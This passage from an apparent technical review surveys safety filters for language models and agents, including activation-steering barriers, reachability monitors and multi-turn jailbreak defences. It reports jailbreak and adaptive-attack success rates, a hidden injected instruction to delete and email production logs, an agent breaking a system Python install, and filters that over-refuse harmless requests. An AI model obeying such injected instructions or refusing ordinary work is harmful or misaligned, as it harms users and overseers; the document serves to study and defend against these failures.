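The simulated transformer had two tokens, each moving on a circle, and a single attention head. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.340 with the new filter, compared with 0.080 with the ordinary CBF filter. No run crossed the threshold with either filter, but 1.3% of runs with the new filter fell below the margin. Singh and colleagues suspect this happened because the simulation moves in steps while the proof assumes continuous time. The new filter also used about 56 times as much control effort as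 the ordinary one. When an adversarial disturbance of up to 0.1 acted on the input, 18% of runs with the new filter crossed the threshold, compared with 55% with the ordinary filter.

The proof assumes an unbounded input and a smooth classifier. It applies only while the state stays in a region where the input can affect the score, and it does not model random token sampling. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models.

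### Correcting activations

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) apply a barrier condition to language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their method, BarrierSteer, changes the activation, which is the vector that layer 20 computes for the latest token. The state z is this activation, and the input u is its change from the previous token. They assume the dynamics are dz/dt = u. The barrier function h is a small neural network trained to distinguish the activations of safe replies from those of unsafe replies.

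At each token, the model proposes a change from the previous activation to the new one. If the new activation breaks the barrier condition, BarrierSteer makes the smallest correction to u that satisfies

∇h(z)·u + αh(z) ≥ 0.

This is the usual quadratic program with a single constraint, so it has a closed-form solution. Suppose h is linear, α is 0.01 (the value used in the main tests), and the proposed activation would take h from 1 to −1. The condition instead requires h to rise by at least 0.01, so the corrected value is 1.01. If h was already −1 and the proposed activation would lower it to −2, the corrected value is −0.98, which stops the decline but leaves the activation unsafe. With α = 1, the second correction would take h to 1.

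Engineers can train separate barriers for separate risks and combine them into one smooth function whose value never exceeds that of the lowest barrier. In a test with Qwen2-1.5B and 14 risk categories, the unmodified model gave harmful replies to 22.8% of prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

The main experiment tested defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce content it should refuse. It covered four model families and ten attack methods. Nine of the methods also supplied training data, but the test used new harmful requests. The tenth, an adaptive attack that optimises its prompts against the defended model, appeared only in the test. The closest baseline, SaP, also treats a classifier as a constraint on activations, but its boundaries are linear and it searches for each correction by gradient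 descent. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Nine attacks: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack: no defence | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70 | 67 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74 | 70 | 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72 | 76 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62 | 63 | 25 |

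BarrierSteer stopped almost all attacks of the nine familiar kinds, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two percentage points on every model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three models' scores changed little, but Qwen2's fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, and SaP caused a similar drop.

Raising α strengthens the defence but makes the model much less useful. On Qwen2, raising it from 0.01 to 1 reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 25% to 3%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 29% to 77% and the MMLU score fell from 56% to 38%. A correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 140 to 191 for SaP, so the method is 58 to 79 times faster.

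### What dz/dt = u leaves out

Under these assumed dynamics, an engineer can hold the activation still by choosing u = 0. Every set of activations is therefore controlled invariant, and the viability kernel equals the constraint set. In the car example, the driver would be able to set the distance to the wall directly. No state is too close to recover from, so the condition cannot be used to detect such states in advance.

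In a real language model, the sampling program picks a token and the network computes a new activation from the whole text, so satisfying the barrier condition at one token gives little assurance about later tokens. Tran and colleagues treat the next activation as the previous one plus a chosen change, but only as a local approximation, and they check the barrier again at every token. They prove that the correction satisfies the barrier condition under this approximation if the learned barrier is right, but this does not rule out harmful text.

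The classifier can learn early signs of a harmful reply from its training data, because Tran and colleagues label every activation in an unsafe reply as unsafe, including those for its harmless opening words. But these predictions are statistical, and the barrier condition does not guarantee that they are correct.

Correcting the current activation also doesn't remove text the model has already produced, such as the first half of some dangerous instructions. *RBCBF* addresses this by rolling the text back. It treats a violation as the result of risk that accumulates along the text, and chooses where to intervene on that basis.

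### Predicting where the text is heading

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, bring in the value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Their state is again the activation of the latest token at layer 20, and the input is a small change to it. The margin function c is 0.5 minus a classifier's probability that the text so far is offensive. They assume that the model always picks the most likely token, so that without intervention each text has only one continuation. A neural network learns

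V(z) = min of c over the present and future tokens.

This formula does not maximise over inputs, so V describes what will happen if nobody intervenes. In the car example, a negative V means that the car will hit the wall if the driver stays asleep, though braking might still prevent it. V is therefore suitable for an alarm, but the set V > 0 is not the viability kernel. The learned V is also only an estimate, because a single activation leaves out much of the information that determines the rest of the text.

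Of the two versions, the one better at early warning flagged offensive text an average of 7 to 10 tokens in advance. On Llama2-7B, it caught 98% of the unsafe completions and passed 75% of the safe ones. If 14% of completions are unsafe, as they were for this model on one test set, about 60% of the alarms would be false.

When V falls below a threshold, the filter tries random changes to the activation within a fixed radius and keeps the one with the highest V, though even that one may not raise V enough. On prompts that would otherwise have led to offensive replies, this version made 54% to 85% of replies inoffensive across five models, compared with 12% to 40% for SaP. The replies also became less relevant to their prompts. One disturbing reply became a harmless but nonsensical one about being in the shoes of a snowstorm. The success rates come from the same offensiveness classifier that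 supplied the training signal, so they do not measure how often that classifier is wrong.

### Barriers over a whole conversation

Some jailbreaks spread a harmful request over several turns, each of which looks harmless alone. Hu, Robey and Liu (2025), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, therefore use one time step per turn. The state x is a list of 768 numbers that summarises the conversation so far, the input q represents the user's next message, and a neural network learns the dynamics from recorded conversations. A second network gives a score p(x, q), which is positive when the next reply is likely to be unsafe. The barrier function is

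φ(x) = max over q of p(x, q) + η,

where η is an adjustable margin. Here negative values are safe. The user plays the part of the disturbance in a robust viability kernel, and the filter can only reject messages.

By the theorem, the conversation stays safe if φ is negative now and every message in an assumed set leads to a state where φ is negative again. Nobody can list all the messages a user might reasonably send, so for training the researchers assume the recorded attack messages are the worst possible. At runtime, the filter calculates p for the message that has just arrived instead of computing the maximum, and rejects the message if p + η is zero or more.

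The researchers trained the filter on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo and applied it to other models. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Setting | Success of three multi-turn attacks | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5%, 45.0%, 40.5% | 66.0% |
| η = 0 | 12.0%, 36.0%, 31.0% | 64.5% |
| η = 0.001 | 4.0%, 18.0%, 15.0% | 46.7% |

The filter also helped against two kinds of attack that were missing from one version's training data. But the MMLU score collapsed with the stricter margin because the filter rejected many ordinary exam questions. The size of that margin shows how little the filter's score p resembles a distance. In one published conversation, the filter rejected a message with p = 0.0002 and accepted a milder one with p = −0.0009. Raising η to 0.001 would have blocked both.

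*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this filter and five other existing defences against seven multi-turn attacks. On average, the attacks succeeded 74.9% of the time against the undefended model and 31.4% against the best of the six defences, so the dialogue barrier did no better than 31.4%. The paper's own defence, which uses no barrier function, reduced the average to 14.5% by training the model to weigh a harmless and a hostile reading of the conversation before it answers.

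### When the classifier is the specification

The main objection to all these methods is that the classifier alone defines what counts as safe, so any proof covers only its score. The car's barrier function also depended on a measurement, but an engineer could check the distance sensor with a tape measure and bound its error. Singh and colleagues show what a similar bound would achieve for text. If two scores never differ by more than 0.04, keeping one 0.1 below the threshold keeps the other at least 0.06 below it. They use this to replace a classifier with a smoother version. Nobody has such a bound for the difference between a toxicity score and actual harm, and it would have to hold even for texts an attacker has chosen to exploit that difference.

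The results on Gemma show why average accuracy is not enough. BarrierSteer stopped every familiar kind of attack on that model, but the adaptive attack often succeeded. This does not contradict the theorem.

Supporters can reply that a conditional guarantee still helps locate faults. The classifier is at fault if harmful text appears while h stays positive, and the correction or the dynamics are at fault if h becomes negative. Miyaoka and Inoue add that a developer can replace or switch off an external filter without retraining the language model. The barrier condition can also improve on the classifier alone. When Tran and colleagues used the same learned barrier only to decide when to apply a fixed correction, it stopped fewer attacks than BarrierSteer.

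There is a good case for using the filters as one layer of defence, especially as BarrierSteer adds so little time, but it is based on the measured reductions and not on forward invariance. The most important evidence for deciding whether to rely on such a filter is how it performs against attackers who adapt to it and how many harmless requests it blocks.

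## Safe sets defined over the outcomes of an AI agent's actions

The classifiers in the previous section score text or hidden activations. When an AI agent controls a machine or uses software tools, engineers can instead define failure by what its actions cause. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents built on language models. In its tests, failure means a collision or a shopping cart that exceeds the user's budget. A small language model estimates from a text description of the situation whether the agent can still avoid failure.

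### The latent safe set

The margin function ℓ(s) depends on the true state of the world, s. In the driving test, ℓ(s) is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in the shopping test, it is the budget minus the cart total. The agent cannot observe s directly and has only a latent state z, which encodes its recent observations and actions. For a language model, z is the text in its context window, converted to vectors.

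The latent safe set contains every latent state z from which some policy keeps the world out of failure forever. It is the viability kernel defined over the agent's information instead of the true state, and V(z) is the corresponding value function.

This definition works only if z contains enough information. If the same text describes a dry road and an icy one, no single value of V is right for both. Under a robust version, z would be safe only if every matching state of the world were safe. Pandya and colleagues simplify by treating z as a single state and averaging V over the possible next observations. With averaging, an action equally likely to lead to a value of 3 or −1 scores 1, despite the 50% chance of disaster. Their driving simulator has no randomness, so averaging does not cause this problem there.

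The safety filter has three parts:

- The monitor Q(z, a) estimates the smallest future margin if the agent takes action a now and then does its best to avoid failure.
- The fallback policy chooses the action with the highest Q.
- The switching rule executes the agent's proposed action if its Q is positive, and the fallback action otherwise.

The filter applies the least-restrictive law with a learned value function. It needs only an agent's proposed action, so it can protect different agents without access to their weights.

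### Refusal and recovery

Most guardrails for language models block whatever they classify as unsafe. A chatbot that declines to answer usually leaves the world as it was. For an agent in charge of a moving car, doing nothing is an input like any other, and it can be the unsafe one. The car in the driving test travels at a constant 10 metres per second and can only steer, so an agent that refuses to choose a direction still hits whatever lies ahead. In the shopping test, refusing to remove items leaves the cart over budget at checkout. (A real shop could block the payment, which would protect the budget but leave the user without the order.)

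"Recovery" here means avoiding a failure that has not yet happened. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead studies how to repair harm that an agent has already caused. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tests whether agents can return a computer to an earlier state, and requires both the screen and the hidden parts of the state to match. For example, a settings page may look the same as before while a program the agent started is still running.

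### Training with a discount

Reinforcement learning estimates Q from simulated experience. Write s⁺ and z⁺ for the next state of the world and the next latent state. Without randomness, the exact Q satisfies

Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(s⁺), max over a⁺ of Q(z⁺, a⁺)}.

Starting with a guess for Q and repeatedly replacing it with the value of the equation's right side can get stuck at a wrong answer. Suppose a car is parked 5 metres from an obstacle and its only action is to stay there. The true value is 5, but the equation becomes Q = min{5, Q}, which holds for every number up to 5. If the first guess is −3, the estimate stays at −3 after every update.

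The discounted safety Bellman equation fixes this by mixing in some of the next margin:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s⁺) + γ min{ℓ(s⁺), max over a⁺ of Q(z⁺, a⁺)}.

Pandya and colleagues use γ = 0.99. For the parked car, the first update changes −3 to 0.05 − 2.97 = −2.92, and every further update removes 1% of the remaining error. The only solution is now 5. In general, a full update shrinks the gap between any two estimates of Q by at least 1%. This property, called contraction, makes repeated updates converge to a single answer.

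The discount also changes what Q means. With γ = 0.99, Q is calculated as though the episode had a 1% chance of ending at each step, with the smallest margin so far as its score. Suppose a car will keep a margin of 5 metres for n steps and then unavoidably crash, which takes the margin to −1. The true value is −1, but the discounted value is 5 − 6 × 0.99ⁿ, which is positive if the crash is at least 19 steps away. With γ = 0.999, the value is wrongly positive only if the crash is at least 183 steps away, but each update removes only 0.1% of the remaining error in the estimate of Q. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, separate accuracy from stability by learning from randomly chosen stretches of many steps, and apply this to humanoid robots.

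*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki et al., 2026) instead uses the earlier remedy of multiplying later margins by a factor that shrinks with time, and proves that the resulting update is still a contraction. The crash 19 steps away then has a value of about −0.83, but a crash 1,000 steps away has a value of about −0.00004, which a neural network would struggle to distinguish from a safe state's value of zero.

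In the driving tests, the agent must also reach a goal, and the training equation includes this requirement. An episode that ends before the car arrives counts as a failure, so the discount makes Q too low instead of too high. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) introduced this version and showed that its exact solution never overstates the set of states from which the goal is safely reachable.

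The model that learns Q is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion parameters. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights, so that the model's scores for possible next tokens become values of Q. For driving, the answer is a single letter meaning left, straight or right. Training took 66 hours and 400,000 iterations on one consumer graphics card.

### Driving from a text description

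The car has a turning radius of 12 metres and must pass two round obstacles. Every half-second, the model receives a written description of the car's position, its heading, and the distances and angles to the obstacles. The table shows how each model did when it made every steering decision. In a few runs the car neither failed nor reached the goal.

| Controller | Year of model | Success | Failure |
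|---|---|---|---|
| Small network with access to the true state | – | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained on outcomes | 2024 | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained on a language model's safety verdicts | 2024 | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, untrained for the task | 2025 | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, untrained for the task | 2024 | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, untrained for the task | 2024 | 22.3% | 72.5% |

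The small model comes within eight percentage points of the controller that has the true state, so the text contains most of the necessary information. Training on outcomes works far better than training on another model's assessment of each action. The comparison with larger models is less informative because they were not trained on the task and are now one to two years old.

The monitor is less reliable than the success rate suggests. Pandya and colleagues tested it by allowing a proposed action and then letting the fallback policy take over. The monitor had approved 99% of the actions from which the fallback succeeded, but it had flagged only 56% of those from which the fallback failed, classifying the other 44% as recoverable. These errors are dangerous because the filter does not intervene until Q reaches zero. The exact discounted solution would err towards caution here, so the errors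 probably come from imperfect learning. Intervening at a positive threshold would catch some of these cases, but the filter would also intervene more often.

### Why a one-step monitor warns too late

Pandya and colleagues also compared their filter with a version of LlamaGuard, an existing safety classifier, that they retrained to predict whether the *next* step would cause a failure. A one-step monitor like this can approve a step when a crash is already unavoidable. On the scale used in the text descriptions, the obstacles have a radius of 10 metres and the car covers 5 metres per step. A car heading straight for the centre of an obstacle must start its tightest turn at least 8.4 metres from the edge to avoid it. At 8 metres it is too late to turn, but the monitor still approves the next step because the car won't hit the obstacle during that step.

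The experiments support this. When the retrained classifier stopped the simulation, it had the lowest failure rate, but no more cars reached the goal than without a guardrail. The team then paired it with a strong recovery policy, which had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered throughout. The success rate still barely improved, because the classifier handed over control too late. The outcome-trained filter had the highest success rate with every Llama agent it protected, even though the team had trained it only once.

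### Shopping and advice

In the shopping test, the cart holds up to ten items, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart contains five items at $15 and five at $8. Removing the five expensive items leaves $40. If the agent first removes one cheap item, the lowest total it can still reach is $47. If it then removes a second cheap item, the lowest total is $54, so it cannot meet the budget even though it has three removals left. As with the spending agent in an earlier section, the current total alone is not enough to determine whether recovery is possible.

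The trained model met the budget for seven of the eight starting carts (87.5%), the same as GPT-4o, while the untrained Llama models did so for four or five (50% to 62.5%). The trained model's untrained version succeeded on five, and a difference of two carts is weak evidence of an improvement. The exact answer is also easy to compute by sorting the prices, so the test mainly checks whether a model can learn it from a web page's text.

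In the third test, the model gives written advice to a driver played by Llama-3.1-8B. One version of the driver has no special instructions. The other does something different from what the model advises unless the advice sounds urgent. When the model gave advice at every step, the first driver's success rate was 84.9%, compared with 82.4% with an untrained adviser, and the second driver's was 53.3%, compared with 42.9%. When the model gave advice only if the monitor flagged the driver's intended action, the first driver's success rate rose from 44.9% without advice to 64.2%, and the second driver's rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The model intervened in 62% of steps with the first driver and 72% with the second.

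The adviser's prompt already contained the correct steering choice, so this test measured the adviser's ability to persuade rather than its judgement. The margin function also does not penalise misleading advice. An adviser trained only on collisions could learn to call everything urgent, and a real driver might then stop listening.

### What remains of the guarantee

If Q were exact, the latent state contained enough information, and the real world behaved like the simulator, the switching rule would keep the agent in the safe set. This argument no longer applies once a neural network estimates Q. A proven bound e on the network's error would restore it, because the filter could then require the estimated Q to exceed e. No such bound exists for this model, and Pandya and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee. They suggest adding a statistical guarantee afterwards with conformal prediction.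 For the controller they tested, a statistical guarantee could hardly bound the failure rate much below the measured 18.8%.

Hsu and colleagues offer a stronger option, in which a supervisor treats the learned policy as untrusted and checks its plans against a model before the machine acts. This resembles the backup method used on the F-16. In the driving test, simulating the fallback would expose cases where the monitor overestimated safety. But the filter would then need an accurate simulator both during training and while the car is moving.

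*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) lists what an engineer must supply for this kind of training: a reward based on the margin function, a simulator that returns the next state, and a choice of observations. The equations f and g are not needed. The simulator must still predict consequences correctly, even for actions nobody would try in reality, because the model learns the boundary of the safe set partly by failing. This is easy for a shopping cart, but a simulator for an agent that negotiates by email would have to predict how people reply. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that reliable simulators are an open problem for many kinds of agent, and that their filter covers only the safety limit it was trained on.

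A learned world model can replace the simulator. Wang and colleagues point out that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned model depends on its data and on how well it generalises. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes filters whose margin function is a classifier trained on examples of failure, so the specification again depends on a classifier, as it did for text.

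### Filters for software agents in 2026

Several newer filters use a language model as the world model. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is one such filter for agents that operate a computer. Before each action, a second model predicts the action's immediate and long-term effects in words and checks them against written policies. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises its plan. In one motivating case, an agent changed a computer's main Python installation to make a project run, which broke other programs that relied on that installation.

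On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, SafePred raised a GPT-4o agent's compliance with the policies from 87% to 99% and its task success from 22% to 35%. On WASP, which tests agents against attacks hidden in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6% and task success from 63.1% to 97.6%. However, the filter does not compute a safe set, and its predictions have no error bound.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on newer models. The strictest setting blocked any action with a bad enough prediction. Each cell in the table gives the result without and then with this filter. The first two columns are scores out of 100 on office-style digital tasks, and the last is the percentage of simulated household tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety.

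| Agent | Digital tasks: safety | Digital tasks: completion | Household tasks: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The filter improved safety on the digital tasks for every agent, but it increased safe success on the household tasks for only one. The predictions often missed risks, especially those several steps ahead. The filter also used 6.3 times as many tokens on the digital tasks. *DreamGuard* (2026) aims to reduce this kind of overhead.

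Zhao and colleagues then inverted the predictions given to Qwen3.5-27B. Its safety score rose to 90.1 while its completion score fell to 13.7, so a high safety score can simply mean that the agent gets little done. Replacing the predictions with a trial run of each action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, did not eliminate violations either. The trial showed what one action would do, but not whether the agent could stay safe afterwards. The one-step driving monitor has the same weakness.

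*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) recovers a formal guarantee by making the state very small. An engineer defines the state as a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether a user has confirmed the change, and lists the possible results of each tool call. The method estimates the probability of each result from logs of past runs, with a margin for error. A filter then calculates the chance of irreversible harm within a fixed number of steps, using the worst probabilities within that margin and the worst choices by the agent. It forbids actions until that chance is below a chosen limit.

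For example, suppose 100 combinations of state and action have uncertain results, and one of them has two possible results and 4,000 logged cases. For 95% confidence across all 100 combinations together, the filter adds 3.2 percentage points to the observed chance of the bad result, so an observed 1% becomes 4.2%. If the logs contain too few cases of an action, the filter treats that action's worst listed result as certain.

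The two researchers tested this in a simulated file system, using logs from a competent agent that never did anything dangerous. A filter that took the logged frequencies at face value certified zero risk, yet an adversarial agent caused harm every time. The researchers' filter prevented all harm while forbidding only 4.2% of the possible combinations of state and action. They also ran seven agents, six of them based on small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, for 150 episodes each. About a quarter of the episodes contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The agents caused harm in 0% to 84.7% of episodes without the filter, and in none of the 1,050 episodes with it.

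Blocking did not always reduce usefulness. One agent's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because, after the filter blocked a premature change of permissions, the agent obtained the confirmation it had skipped.

The guarantee requires that the chosen facts capture everything in the history that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei show that if the facts leave out history that can shift the probabilities of a call's results by a total of η, the bound on risk over T steps can grow by Tη/2. For a ten-step task, an η of 0.01 can add five percentage points to the bound. When the researchers deliberately left out the fact about confirmation, a statistical test on the logs detected the problem, but passing the test does not prove that the list is complete.

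The method also assumes that the agent can always stop and hand control to a person without causing harm. This assumption is reasonable for the simulated file system, but it fails for the car that cannot brake, and it may fail for a software agent that stops halfway through moving a company's database to a new server.
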